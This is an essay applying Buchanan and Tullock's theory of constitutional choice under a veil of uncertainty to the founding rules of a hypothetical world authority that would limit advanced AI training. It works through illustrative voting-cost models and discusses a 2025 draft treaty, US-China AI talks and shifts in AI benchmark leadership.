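# The veil of uncertainty and the founding of a world enforcer for advanced AI

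## Founding rules, rent-seeking and a world enforcer

In the economics of constitutions, the veil of uncertainty is real people's inability to predict how a general, lasting rule will affect them personally. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people in this position will pick fair rules out of self-interest, because an unfair rule could hurt any of them.

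Fair rules for international limits on artificial intelligence would be hard to write. A world authority able to stop dangerous AI development would need founding rules, and the people writing them would work for particular governments and companies that could gain or lose a great deal from the wording.

### Choosing the rules and playing by them

Before a card game, four players agree on the stakes, the trump suit and what happens after a misdeal. Once the cards are dealt, each tries to win, and nobody minds a player making the most of a good hand. But if a player saw that her hand was full of clubs and then proposed clubs as trumps, the others would object, even though the same proposal would have bothered no one before the deal.

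Economists call an agreement on the rules for later decisions a constitutional choice, and a decision made under existing rules an in-period choice. A parliament makes an in-period choice when it sets this year's income tax, and a constitutional choice when it requires a two-thirds majority for future tax rises. Adopting a club's bylaws or a treaty's voting clauses is also a constitutional choice, even though neither is called a constitution.

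Buchanan won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986, largely for work on this distinction. He and Tullock, a lawyer by training, helped to found the field now called constitutional political economy. Most economists study what people do under given constraints, whereas those in this field study which constraints people would choose to live under. They start by assuming that people are no more public-spirited in politics than in markets. This does not require everyone to be greedy. Buchanan and Tullock objected to theories that explained shopkeepers' behaviour by self-interest and officials' by devotion to the common good, without explaining why the same people would have different motives in office. But if officials will bend policy towards their own ends, the people who write a constitution will presumably try to bend the constitution towards theirs.

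### Rent-seeking, and why founding privileges are worth more

Rent-seeking means spending effort to gain a privilege or transfer through politics instead of producing something of value. Tullock described the waste it causes in 1967, and the economist Anne Krueger coined the term in 1974.

Suppose a government will grant one of four firms the sole licence to import some good, and the licence is worth 100. Each firm lobbies, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the lobbying. If the other three firms together spend Y, a firm that spends x has an expected net gain of 100x/(x+Y) − x. It will raise x until one more unit of spending adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 100Y/(x+Y)² = 1. If the four firms are identical, each spends 18.75, so together they spend 75 to win a licence worth 100. The winner gains 81.25 after its lobbying costs, and the three losers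 are each down 18.75. If the money went on lawyers and campaigns, the contest has used up many skilled people's time and produced nothing, and consumers still face a monopoly.

Suppose the licence yields 10 a year. If an ordinary statute grants it, there might be an even chance each year that a new majority repeals it. Ignoring interest, the expected total is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20. If the constitution grants it, repeal is harder, so the yearly chance of losing it might be one in twenty and the expected total would be 200. By the formula above, the four firms would together spend 15 fighting over the statute and 150 fighting over the constitutional clause. These figures are invented, but in general, the longer a privilege is likely to last, the more it is worth spending to win it.

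Holders of some founding privileges can also block their repeal. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its substantive decisions, and an amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five, so none of them can lose the veto without consenting. A state with such a right can trade its consent for favours on other matters.

However, founding rules should be harder to rig than ordinary legislation, because a state that dislikes a draft treaty can refuse to sign it, while an outvoted minority in a parliament has to live with the result. In practice, how much this protects a state depends on its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it stays out. A large country whose absence would wreck the agreement can hold out for better terms, but a small one that faces sanctions for staying out has little bargaining power.

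### What a world enforcer would do

A world enforcer is a hypothetical global authority with a narrow mandate and the power to stop forbidden AI activity anywhere. It would limit what developers may build, inspect them for compliance, grant exemptions for harmless or valuable uses, and punish violators. The International Atomic Energy Agency does some of this for nuclear material, but its inspectors can only report violations, and states decide how to respond.

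In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a detailed plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Member states would do much of the enforcement themselves, so the coalition is not quite a single world authority, but its founders would face most of the same choices as the founders of one.

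The limits apply mainly to training, the computation that produces an AI model, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations). The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can make up for less computation. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and states could escalate to other means of disrupting a forbidden project.

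### The rules founders would fight over

The first issue is who gets seats on the governing body. Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, which could admit others later. They reason that no agreement can work without these two and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Both points seem right, but every other country would live under limits that two governments could revise, and countries such as India or France would care a great deal about who decides on new members.

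On a council of two, any decision that needs both members gives each of them a veto. On a larger council, the voting threshold also gives members the power to block decisions, though less obviously. If fifteen states vote, blocking a proposal takes eight of them under a simple majority rule but only four under a three-quarters rule. A government that fears AI will want restrictions to be easy to tighten and hard to loosen, while one whose companies are waiting to resume training will want the opposite. Both can describe the rule they prefer as the prudent one.

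The choice of baseline, the level or date from which the limits count, also affects who gains. Training DeepSeek-R1 from China and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, two openly available models of 2025, took roughly four and five times the computation that the draft would allow, respectively. People could keep using existing models under the plan, but a latecomer could not train a new one on the same scale. This seems to favor whoever is ahead at signing. Yet the drafters list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks, since a leader that must stop cannot stay ahead by moving faster. Negotiators could sincerely disagree for years about which effect is larger.

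Exemptions are easier to exploit unnoticed. The draft exempts AI built for a particular application, such as self-driving cars, and would require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods. Somebody must decide whether a system for designing drugs or routing military supplies counts as a narrow application, and which methods to approve. A company would pay well for a favourable decision. The founders cannot settle every such case in advance, but they do choose who will decide and how much discretion those people will have.

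Control of the inspectors also matters, because whoever appoints them gets a look inside rivals' facilities and may also get to choose which suspicions to follow up. Under the plan, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. The drafts make special provision for the United States and China to verify compliance independently. States without large intelligence services would have to trust the common inspectors or one of the two powers.

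The founders would also have to say when the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He expects organisations with a financial stake in AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition that would relax the limits, regardless of its intended purpose. Other actors might spend resources on keeping the limits in place after AI had become safe. Either effort is rent-seeking when it aims to secure or preserve an advantage over competitors. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for going further, with a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. That seems sensible, since nobody can write good safety criteria for systems that do not exist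 yet, but it would also make seats in that organisation very valuable.

### How things stand in December 2026

No world enforcer for AI exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed was missing, and nothing announced since limits what the United States or China may train.

The American and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. Over the next two days, both announced a formal dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. According to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November. The American side calls it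 the Super Intelligence Dialogue; "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This gives an enforcer little to work with, because the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone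 would monitor compliance. Neither side seems to have publicised any separate session of the dialogue in November. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump has said that the two countries could work together on safeguards. He has also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Meanwhile, other countries have been joining two rival groupings described in The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, though neither looks like an enforcer. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, now has 37 members. The American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories.

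Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards. The companies therefore hire their own inspectors and help write the tests. Perhaps this was necessary to get all six to sign quickly. It is still a small example of how founders use control over inspectors when they know whether they will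 be inspected.

Since nobody has founded a world enforcer, any judgement about how its founders would behave has to rest on theory, on analogies with other constitutions and treaties, and on proposals like the one above. Buchanan and Tullock's argument works best when the people writing the rules don't yet know their own positions, but delegates from Washington, Beijing or a leading AI company would already have a fair idea of theirs. It is an open question whether founders who know whom they represent can still be uncertain enough about their own future to write fair rules.

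## Why uncertain founders would choose fair rules

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, begin with individuals who want different things from politics. Each may be selfish, altruistic or something in between. Before these people can decide anything together, they need a voting rule, but they also need a rule for choosing the voting rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock end this regress by assuming that everyone must agree to the constitution. The constitution may then let a majority, or even one official, make later decisions. A sensible person will sign it knowing that some of those decisions will go against him, if he expects to benefit overall in the long run.

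They add that replacing "individual" with "group" throughout would not change the results much, so the argument can apply to states and laboratories instead of citizens. They still prefer to write about individuals because only individual minds make choices. This matters for delegates, who may care about their own careers as well as their country's position.

### What each voting rule costs

Chapter 6 of the book, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, analyzes which voting rule such a person would want. Any rule exposes him to two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses he expects from decisions that other people make against his interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they are zero under unanimity because he can block any decision that would hurt him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of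 people who must agree. If any five members out of ten can pass a proposal, the others can replace a member who asks too much for her vote with someone who asks for less. If all ten must agree, every vote is needed, so each member can gain by holding out, and the group may never reach decisions that would have benefited everyone.

Suppose ten founders of an enforcer must settle how many of them, K, have to agree before it acts. One founder expects external costs of (10 − K)² and decision costs of K². Buchanan and Tullock drew the two cost curves without numbers, so these formulas are invented for illustration. The best rule for this founder is the value of K with the lowest total cost.

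| K | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if adverse decisions hurt three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 | 244 |
| 3 | 49 | 9 | 58 | 156 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 84 |
| 7 | 9 | 49 | 58 | 76 |
| 8 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 76 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first case the total is lowest at K = 5. Adverse decisions might hurt three times as much if the enforcer could close a country's data centres instead of inspecting them. The founder would then accept slower decisions in return for more protection, and its best K would be 7 or 8. In general, if adverse decisions hurt *a* times as much as in the first case, the total is *a*(10 − K)² + K², and the best K is the whole number closest to 10*a*/(1 + *a*).

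A founder sure of always being on the winning side expects no external costs, so its *a* is zero. Only the decision costs remain, so it prefers K = 1. This rule would let any of the ten act in the name of all, and Buchanan and Tullock warn against confusing it with a rule that gives one named person all the power. In their example, a town where anybody may order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense would spend far too much on streets. A founder that feels safe under K = 1 must therefore believe that the other nine would never use the rule against it. It would do better still under a rule that named it as the only decision-maker.

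Uncertainty gives the founders roughly the same *a*. If none of them can tell who will lose the later votes, each expects an average share of the harm, and all ten want K = 5. Once they can tell, they disagree about K, even though none of them has become greedier. A founder that expects a quarter of the average harm wants K = 2, and one that expects three times the average wants 7 or 8.

A founder can use the same sums to decide when to keep a matter away from the enforcer. Suppose it expects to lose 60 if every state goes on policing AI by itself. In the first case it would accept any rule from K = 3 to K = 7, since its expected loss under each is less than 60. When adverse decisions hurt three times as much, its expected loss is 76 even under the best rule, so it would prefer no common authority over that matter. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to reason this way about powers to confiscate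 property, and to insist on something close to unanimity or else leave things in private hands. A reasonable constitution would therefore use several voting rules, depending on how much damage a decision could do.

Buchanan and Tullock saw simple majority as one of many possible rules, and rarely the best one. In *The Importance of Uncertainty in a Two-Stage Theory of Constitutions* (2001), Dennis Mueller worked out conditions under which simple majority is the best rule, using different assumptions about what people are uncertain of when they write the constitution.

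### Six conditions for a partisan rule

A partisan rule is one that founders choose because it favours an identifiable founder or group. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people at any constitutional stage would probably be too uncertain to want one. To support this, they listed the conditions that must hold before a rational, self-interested person would back one. Applied to founders, the six conditions, all of which must hold, are as follows.

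1. The founder can predict what kinds of issue will come up.
2. On some of these issues, it can predict what would happen under the rule that is best for the average member.
3. It expects to do worse on some of them than it would under a different rule.
4. There is a particular alternative that would give it better results on those issues.
5. Its gain on those issues is larger than everything it would lose from the alternative elsewhere, including the losses from a generally less efficient rule.
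6. The others will agree to the alternative.

Buchanan and Tullock conceded that the first four conditions may often hold. For example, a founder whose companies will want exemptions from the limits may expect a majority of the ten founders to refuse them. If it has two dependable allies, it might propose that any three founders can grant an exemption. That founder has met the first four conditions, but the same clause would let any three other founders exempt a rival's military project, next year or in twenty years. To be sure of gaining on balance, the founder would have to foresee who will ask for exemptions and who will be allied with whom. Buchanan and Tullock therefore doubted the fifth condition. They thought that even a dictator free to write the constitution himself might settle for generally efficient rules, because he would need to be almost omniscient to do better for himself.

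They thought the sixth condition would fail because everyone has to sign, and people do not sign away their interests for someone else's benefit.

The doubt about the fifth condition is reasonable for a national constitution, which will govern disputes as different as taxes and divorce. The doubt is weaker for an enforcer, because its narrow mandate would cover fewer kinds of questions and its founders would have less to foresee.

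The sixth condition depends heavily on the assumption of unanimity, which Buchanan and Tullock introduced without much defence. The rules may also bind people who did not sign them. If two governments, or ten, found an enforcer with authority over the whole world, their unanimous consent protects each of them from the others but does nothing to protect the countries that did not take part. Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue in *The Reason of Rules* that a contract loses its legitimacy if some people agree on its terms and impose them on others. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* argues that when a small group writes the constitution, its members are no longer behind the veil and set themselves up as an oligarchy. That seems too quick, because a founder can belong to a small group and still not know whether it will be ahead in twenty years. However, it does know that it is a founder, and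 founders can easily agree on rules that favour them over everybody else.

People may also consent to a partisan rule because refusing would be worse, as the other founding members of the United Nations did when they accepted the veto of the permanent five. Buchanan and Tullock allowed for such cases when they excluded from their theory societies divided into permanent camps with one clearly dominant.

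### Where the uncertainty comes from

Buchanan returned to the subject in 1985 with the economist Geoffrey Brennan, and they traced the uncertainty to two properties of rules. One is generality, meaning that a rule applies to everyone alike and names no party, so it covers many cases. The other is durability, or how long people expect the rule to last.

Their example of generality is a dairy farmer. He would almost certainly oppose a cut in the government's support for milk prices, because it would make him poorer. But he might favour a rule that stopped politicians from interfering with any price. He would lose the support for milk but might pay less for other things whose prices the government had been holding up, so he can't easily tell whether he would be better or worse off. A farmer who lives almost entirely off the milk subsidy can tell that he would be worse off, so a general rule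 will leave some people much less uncertain than others.

The longer a rule lasts, the harder it is for anyone to say whom it will help. Brennan and Buchanan point out that a balanced-budget rule would mean nothing if it applied to a single year's budget. A party knows whether it is in government this year and what it wants to spend, but over thirty years it will probably be in opposition at some point, and may then be glad that the other side cannot borrow freely.

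Brennan and Buchanan also argue that someone who cannot tell how a rule will affect him will concentrate on avoiding disaster. He would turn down, for instance, a scheme that let one randomly chosen citizen imprison anybody. He will agree to arrangements whose results he could accept wherever he ended up, which is what they mean by "fair". Fairness in this sense demands less than equality, because a rule can produce winners and losers as long as the losers could have accepted it in advance.

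Drafters therefore partly control the amount of uncertainty, because they can choose wording that covers more cases or lasts longer. Brennan and Buchanan expected people to approach complete uncertainty this way, but not to reach it. General wording has a second benefit, which Buchanan and Tullock noted in 1962. If a collective body can act only through general measures, its decisions are less likely to single anyone out for harm, so external costs fall and people will accept a lower voting threshold. In the ten-founder example, halving the external costs lowers the best K from 5 to 3. This could appeal to founders who want an enforcer to act quickly but fear what it might do to them.

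### Real uncertainty and imagined ignorance

The veil most readers know from political philosophy is John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know who they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the choosers do not know their class, race, sex, talents, wealth or values, or their society's history, and they cannot estimate the odds of being any particular person. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences. Rawls called them artificial persons in a thought experiment, and he argued that they would give priority to the worst-off position. Philosophers still dispute this, for example in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018).

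The economist John Harsanyi used a thinner veil. His chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires but not which of these people he is. The chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of them, so he picks whatever gives the highest average utility.

Suppose three founders will end up first, second and third in AI and are choosing between two rules. Under the looser rule, the first-place founder gets 100, the second 60 and the third 20. Under the tighter rule, they get 60, 50 and 40. Harsanyi's chooser takes the looser rule because its average payoff is higher, 60 against 50. If Rawls is right about his choosers, they take the tighter rule because it gives the last founder 40 instead of 20.

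Buchanan's founders know who they are. Brennan and Buchanan doubted that real people could choose as if they had forgotten who they were while still remembering it. The economist Bryan Caplan made the point more bluntly in a 2010 Econlib post, writing that Buchanan's veil is not a game of "let's pretend". A king can remember that he is king, as long as he looks for rules from which he, like everyone else, can expect to benefit. According to Caplan, Buchanan's standard example was the law on liability for accidents. A driver may know a great deal about himself, but he doesn't know whether he will one day injure somebody or be injured, and neither do most other drivers. Nearly all of them could therefore agree on how much the person at fault should pay.

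This makes the theory usable for real negotiations, but its conclusion then depends on how uncertain the negotiators are. Say one of the three founders gives itself a 70% chance of coming first, 20% of coming second and 10% of coming third. It expects 84 from the looser rule and 56 from the tighter one. Another founder, with the same chances in reverse order, expects 36 from the looser rule and 44 from the tighter one. The two founders disagree even though they are equally unsure of their futures. For them to want the same rule, their chances would have to be similar as well as uncertain.

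Rawls hid so much from the people making the agreement because he saw a problem in John Locke's older version of the social contract, in which they know everything about themselves. Locke assumed that most of them would still give up equal political rights in order to live under a government, which leaves the vote to men of property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought this happened because people in a strong position can use it as a threat.

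### Disagreeing about what a rule will do

Founders can be uncertain about their own position and about how a rule will work. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, separate these. A person's preference between two rules combines an interest, what he wants to happen, with a theory about what each rule would bring about. They suggest that the idea of politics as a contract mainly concerns interests and the idea of politics as dialogue mainly concerns theories.

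Imagine two founders who object to surprise inspections. The first runs many data centres and would rather not have inspectors in them. The second runs hardly any, but thinks surprise visits would drive researchers to hide their work. Good evidence about inspections elsewhere might change the second founder's mind. The first would probably remain opposed unless it became less certain that it would be the one with the data centres.

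Buchanan and Tullock expected uncertain founders to disagree only because they estimated the costs of a rule differently, and they thought reasonable discussion could narrow these differences of opinion. They compared it to the talk among players before a game. This may be too optimistic for an enforcer. Players of an established game have seen many rounds, but nobody has watched a global authority inspect AI developers, so founders would have little evidence that might settle their disagreements. Founders could also disguise their interests as opinions about how a rule would work, and this would be hard to detect.

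Ignorance about how a rule works can even help founders choose fairly. If a founder cannot tell whether a freeze on training would help or hurt today's leader, it has less selfish reason to fight for or against the freeze. But founders that misjudge a rule's effects can unanimously adopt one that turns out to favour somebody.

Founders whose positions are equally uncertain can still disagree because their beliefs differ. In the ten-founder example, suppose half estimate the harm from adverse decisions as in the first case, while the other half think it is three times as great. The first group wants K = 5 and the second wants 7 or 8, just as if their interests differed. They could compromise on 6, which raises the first group's costs from 50 to 52 and the second group's from 76 to 84. These increases are small if the alternative is no agreement. It would be harder to compromise with a founder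 that believed AI was harmless and the enforcer would only do damage.

Schaefer (2020), in *Rationality, uncertainty, and unanimity*, raises a more fundamental objection. He models people who maximise expected utility, must agree unanimously and are unsure how institutions work. He adds the assumption that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. He concludes that their agreement fails to justify the rules they agree on, and that anyone who wants to save the argument must say which assumption to drop. Founders might still agree in the way Buchanan and Tullock predicted, but their unanimity would be weaker evidence that they had chosen well.

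### From uncertainty to agreement

Even with identical beliefs and identical chances, founders need not choose a fair rule. Take ten founders who each start with 100, and a clause that will give one of them a privilege worth 90 while costing each of the other nine 12. If every founder has a one-in-ten chance of getting the privilege, each expects to lose 1.8 and should vote against the clause. Nor would anyone spend money lobbying for it, since nobody can yet steer the privilege towards itself. (They might lobby hard later, if some official gets to decide who receives it.)

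Now suppose that the privilege takes only 10 from each of the other nine founders and gives all 90 to the tenth, so nothing is wasted. A risk-neutral founder, which cares only about the average result, is indifferent to the clause because it expects to gain as much as it loses. Uncertainty gives founders a selfish reason to reject rules that waste resources, but they have a selfish reason to reject rules that merely redistribute resources only if they also dislike risk.

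This gives more protection when the stakes are higher. Economists often model dislike of risk by assuming that people value wealth in proportion to its square root. Such a founder would pay about 1.7 of its 100 to remove the clause. If the clause took 50 from each loser instead of 10, the founder would pay about 24. So cautious founders have a strong reason to keep out clauses that could ruin them but only a weak reason to keep out clauses that impose small losses, and a treaty can hold many of these. Some founders may not be cautious at all. A government that thinks it is losing the AI race might welcome a gamble that the leader would refuse.

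The economist Christian Müller attacked the claim that uncertainty leads to fairness, first in *The Veil of Uncertainty Unveiled* (1998) and then, in German, in *Brauchen wir einen Schleier der Unkenntnis?* (1999), or "Do we need a veil of ignorance?". The German paper contains a simple model in which the agreement is threatened by a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Müller found that players who are uncertain of their positions may settle on a discriminatory rule or fail to agree at all, while players who know their positions always end up with a fair rule. Buchanan and Rawls had led people to expect the opposite.

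An invented game shows how such results can arise. Two founders get 3 each if both observe limits on AI, and 1 each if neither does. If only one observes them, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. They can adopt a fair rule that binds both or a discriminatory rule that binds only one. Each proposes a rule, and if the proposals differ, they adopt neither and get 1 each.

First suppose that the founders know who is who. Neither will propose a rule that binds only itself, since its payoff could be 0 and would never exceed 1. Each can work out that the other won't propose such a rule, so neither has a reason to propose one that binds only the other side, which leaves only the fair rule.

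Now suppose that a coin toss will decide, after the founders sign, which of them the discriminatory rule binds. Each expects 2.5 from that rule, which is less than the 3 from the fair rule but more than the 1 from having no rule. A founder that expects the other to propose the discriminatory rule should therefore propose it too. If they guess wrongly about each other, they get no rule. Talking beforehand would probably solve this, because both prefer the fair rule. But if cheating alone is worth 7 instead of 5, each expects 3.5 from the discriminatory rule, and two risk-neutral founders would deliberately choose it. The loser of the coin toss would then have good reason to leave the agreement, since it would get 0 by staying and could get 1 without any rule.

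Uncertainty is still useful despite the example, because when founders know their positions, the fair outcome depends on each of them being able to refuse and still get 1. Suppose the stronger founder can impose sanctions that leave the weaker one with −1 if it will not sign. A rule that binds only the weaker founder gives it 0, so it may well accept. Müller himself asked why real people have so much trouble reaching consensus if a fair agreement comes so easily without a veil. Unequal outside options are probably part of the answer, and in a negotiation over AI the founders would have a good idea of whose were better.

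## What the founders of an enforcer would know about themselves

Every founder of a world enforcer would know how many chips it has of its own, how good its best models are and who its allies are. Buchanan and Tullock's argument can still hold despite some of this knowledge, because it requires only that founders be uncertain about how the rules will treat them later. Their six conditions for a partisan rule, all of which must hold, can be used to check how much of that uncertainty would remain.

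### The six conditions, one by one

A founder must first be able to predict what kinds of issue will come up. An enforcer would repeatedly decide the same few matters, such as how large a training run may be, who gets an exemption and when to relax the limits, so founders could predict most of the agenda for the first several years when they signed. But if somebody found a way to build dangerous systems with very little computation, many disputes would be about research instead of chips, and a founder with a lot of chips might have fought for the wrong clauses.

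The second condition is that the founder can predict what would happen under the rule that is best for the average member. With a few dozen known members, it could do this by counting votes. The founder must also expect to do worse on some issues under this rule than under another, and most founders would expect that.

The fourth condition concerns alternative rules, and it isn't hard to think of some that would suit a powerful founder better. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of members' economies. The biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. An enforcer could similarly allocate votes by computing power.

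The fifth condition is that the founder's gain on those issues outweighs everything it loses elsewhere. Suppose a clause lets whichever state has the most computing power approve exemptions. A state gains 10 from the clause in a year when it is ahead and loses 20 in a year when it is behind, so it expects a net gain if it thinks it will be ahead more than two-thirds of the time. A government that puts its chance of being ahead at 90% expects to gain 7 a year (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), while one that puts it at 40% expects to lose 8.

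Because the enforcer's mandate would be narrow, a state's position in AI would affect its interests in nearly every dispute. Its gains and losses would therefore not average out as they might in national politics. It would mainly have to forecast whether it will stay ahead in AI.

A leading state might still hesitate to exempt its own projects, because the exemption may make the enforcer worse at preventing a catastrophe that would harm the leader along with everyone else. If the exemption clause adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe in which the state would lose 1,000, the expected loss is 10 a year, which is more than the gain of 7. But a government that thinks the added risk is only a tenth as large would still want the clause. Many other privileges, such as a permanent seat or the contract to supply monitoring equipment, hardly affect safety.

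The last condition, that the others agree, is easier to meet if a few powerful states found the body alone or if weak states are afraid to refuse. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China would sign first and expects them to press other states to follow. Suppose a small state would get 40 with no enforcer, 30 under an enforcer with a partisan rule, and 20 if it stayed outside and faced sanctions. It would sign, even though the enforcer leaves it worse off than it would be without one.

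### When one side expects to stay ahead

Buchanan and Tullock saw part of this problem. According to *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, their analysis has "little relevance" for a society in which class, racial or religious divisions make lasting coalitions predictable and one coalition has a clear advantage when people write the constitution. Members of the dominant group then have no economic reason to give everyone else an equal part in government. They might do it for other reasons, but Buchanan and Tullock thought the weaker groups would rarely believe the offer was for their benefit.

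Relations between the United States and China over AI look similar. Each country already leads a group of friendly states, and American companies have the better models. If the United States proposed generous rules now, China would probably suspect that they hid some disadvantage to it.

Buchanan and Tullock warned against overstating the exception. They argued that their analysis can still hold when groups differ widely, as long as people can move between them, because coalitions then tend not to last. For example, a poor family whose children may become rich has some reason to care how the rules treat the rich. The analysis fails completely only among people who do not really form a society.

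It is debatable whether states form a society in this sense. They also can't move from one group to another as a family can, so mobility among founders has to mean the leader and a follower trading places, which one can try to measure.

### How often the lead in AI changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index of what AI models can do. Its 2026 table lists the models that had set a new record on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, seventeen more models had taken the top spot, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks.

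These figures make the lead look less secure than it was, because companies often beat their own records. The top spot passed from one company to another only about eight times up to April 2026, or ten if one includes 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-setting models. Between September 2024 and April 2026, Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI twice and stayed ahead of it for only about three weeks each time.

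Sometimes it is unclear who is ahead. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Epoch warns that scores can shift when it adds new data, and that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

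A company that leads today therefore has good reason to doubt that it will lead without interruption for the next few years. However, every record-holder came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, all of which Epoch lists as American, so the leading country did not change in more than three years. A company outside these three would also have little evidence that it would ever take the lead, and might see them as something like a ruling class.

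China is not far behind the United States. One of its strongest models, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, came out in May 2026 with a score of 153.2, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. The record in May was 161.3, about eight points higher. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress. Finke also assumes an American lead of around seven months.

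The American lead may be fragile, but a small gap can be very stable, as when one runner always finishes just ahead of another. Benchmark scores are also only part of a state's position. Its chips and data centres would matter too under an enforcer's rules, and these probably change more slowly than benchmark records.

So laboratories seem to be better candidates for the veil of uncertainty than states. If the three leading companies had to write rules for one another, each might want rules that treated the company in second place well. Washington and Beijing have more reason to expect their present places to last. But three years is a short record, and governments have been badly wrong before about whether their places would last.

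Finke thinks signatories' preferences may depend sensitively on the gap between the top two states. If the gap is larger and the leader mainly cares about reducing risk, the agreement could use more accurate tests of whether AI is safe, even if these are harder for others to verify. His advice on withdrawal shows how closely a drafter can fit a rule to present positions. He recommends a notice period of only four months, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If an outsider began building one, the signatories could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of the outsider. This is a sensible way to reassure the signatories, though it offers the outsider no reassurance.

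### What delegates and forecasters know

A delegate's own future may be far less certain than that of the country she represents. An American official who helps write the rules could later work for an AI company, the enforcer or a university, so she may not know whether she will spend the next decade on the side of the inspectors. If she could choose freely, she might write fairer inspection rules than her government would like.

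A delegate usually can't choose freely, because she has instructions and other people at home have to ratify the result. President Woodrow Wilson took a leading part in founding the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate refused to ratify the treaty and the United States never joined. A delegate's uncertainty about her own future is also limited. An American delegate who doesn't know which job she will have next still knows that she will be an American.

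Some delegates would know more about their own futures than their governments know about their countries' futures. An official who expects to run the inspectorate has a reason to want a large one with few checks on it. Delegates from AI companies may have seen models that their employers have not released, so they could have a better idea of next year's ranking than anyone who relies on public benchmarks.

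Better forecasts might make all the founders less uncertain, depending on what they predict. Founders could learn which clauses to fight for from a forecast of which country will have the most computing power, but they couldn't learn who will first build an AI that can design new pathogens from a forecast of when it will exist. Good forecasts can also make a leading country less confident. In the exemption example, a government that cuts its estimated chance of staying ahead from 90% to 60% goes from expecting a gain of 7 a year to expecting a loss of 2, and should drop the clause.

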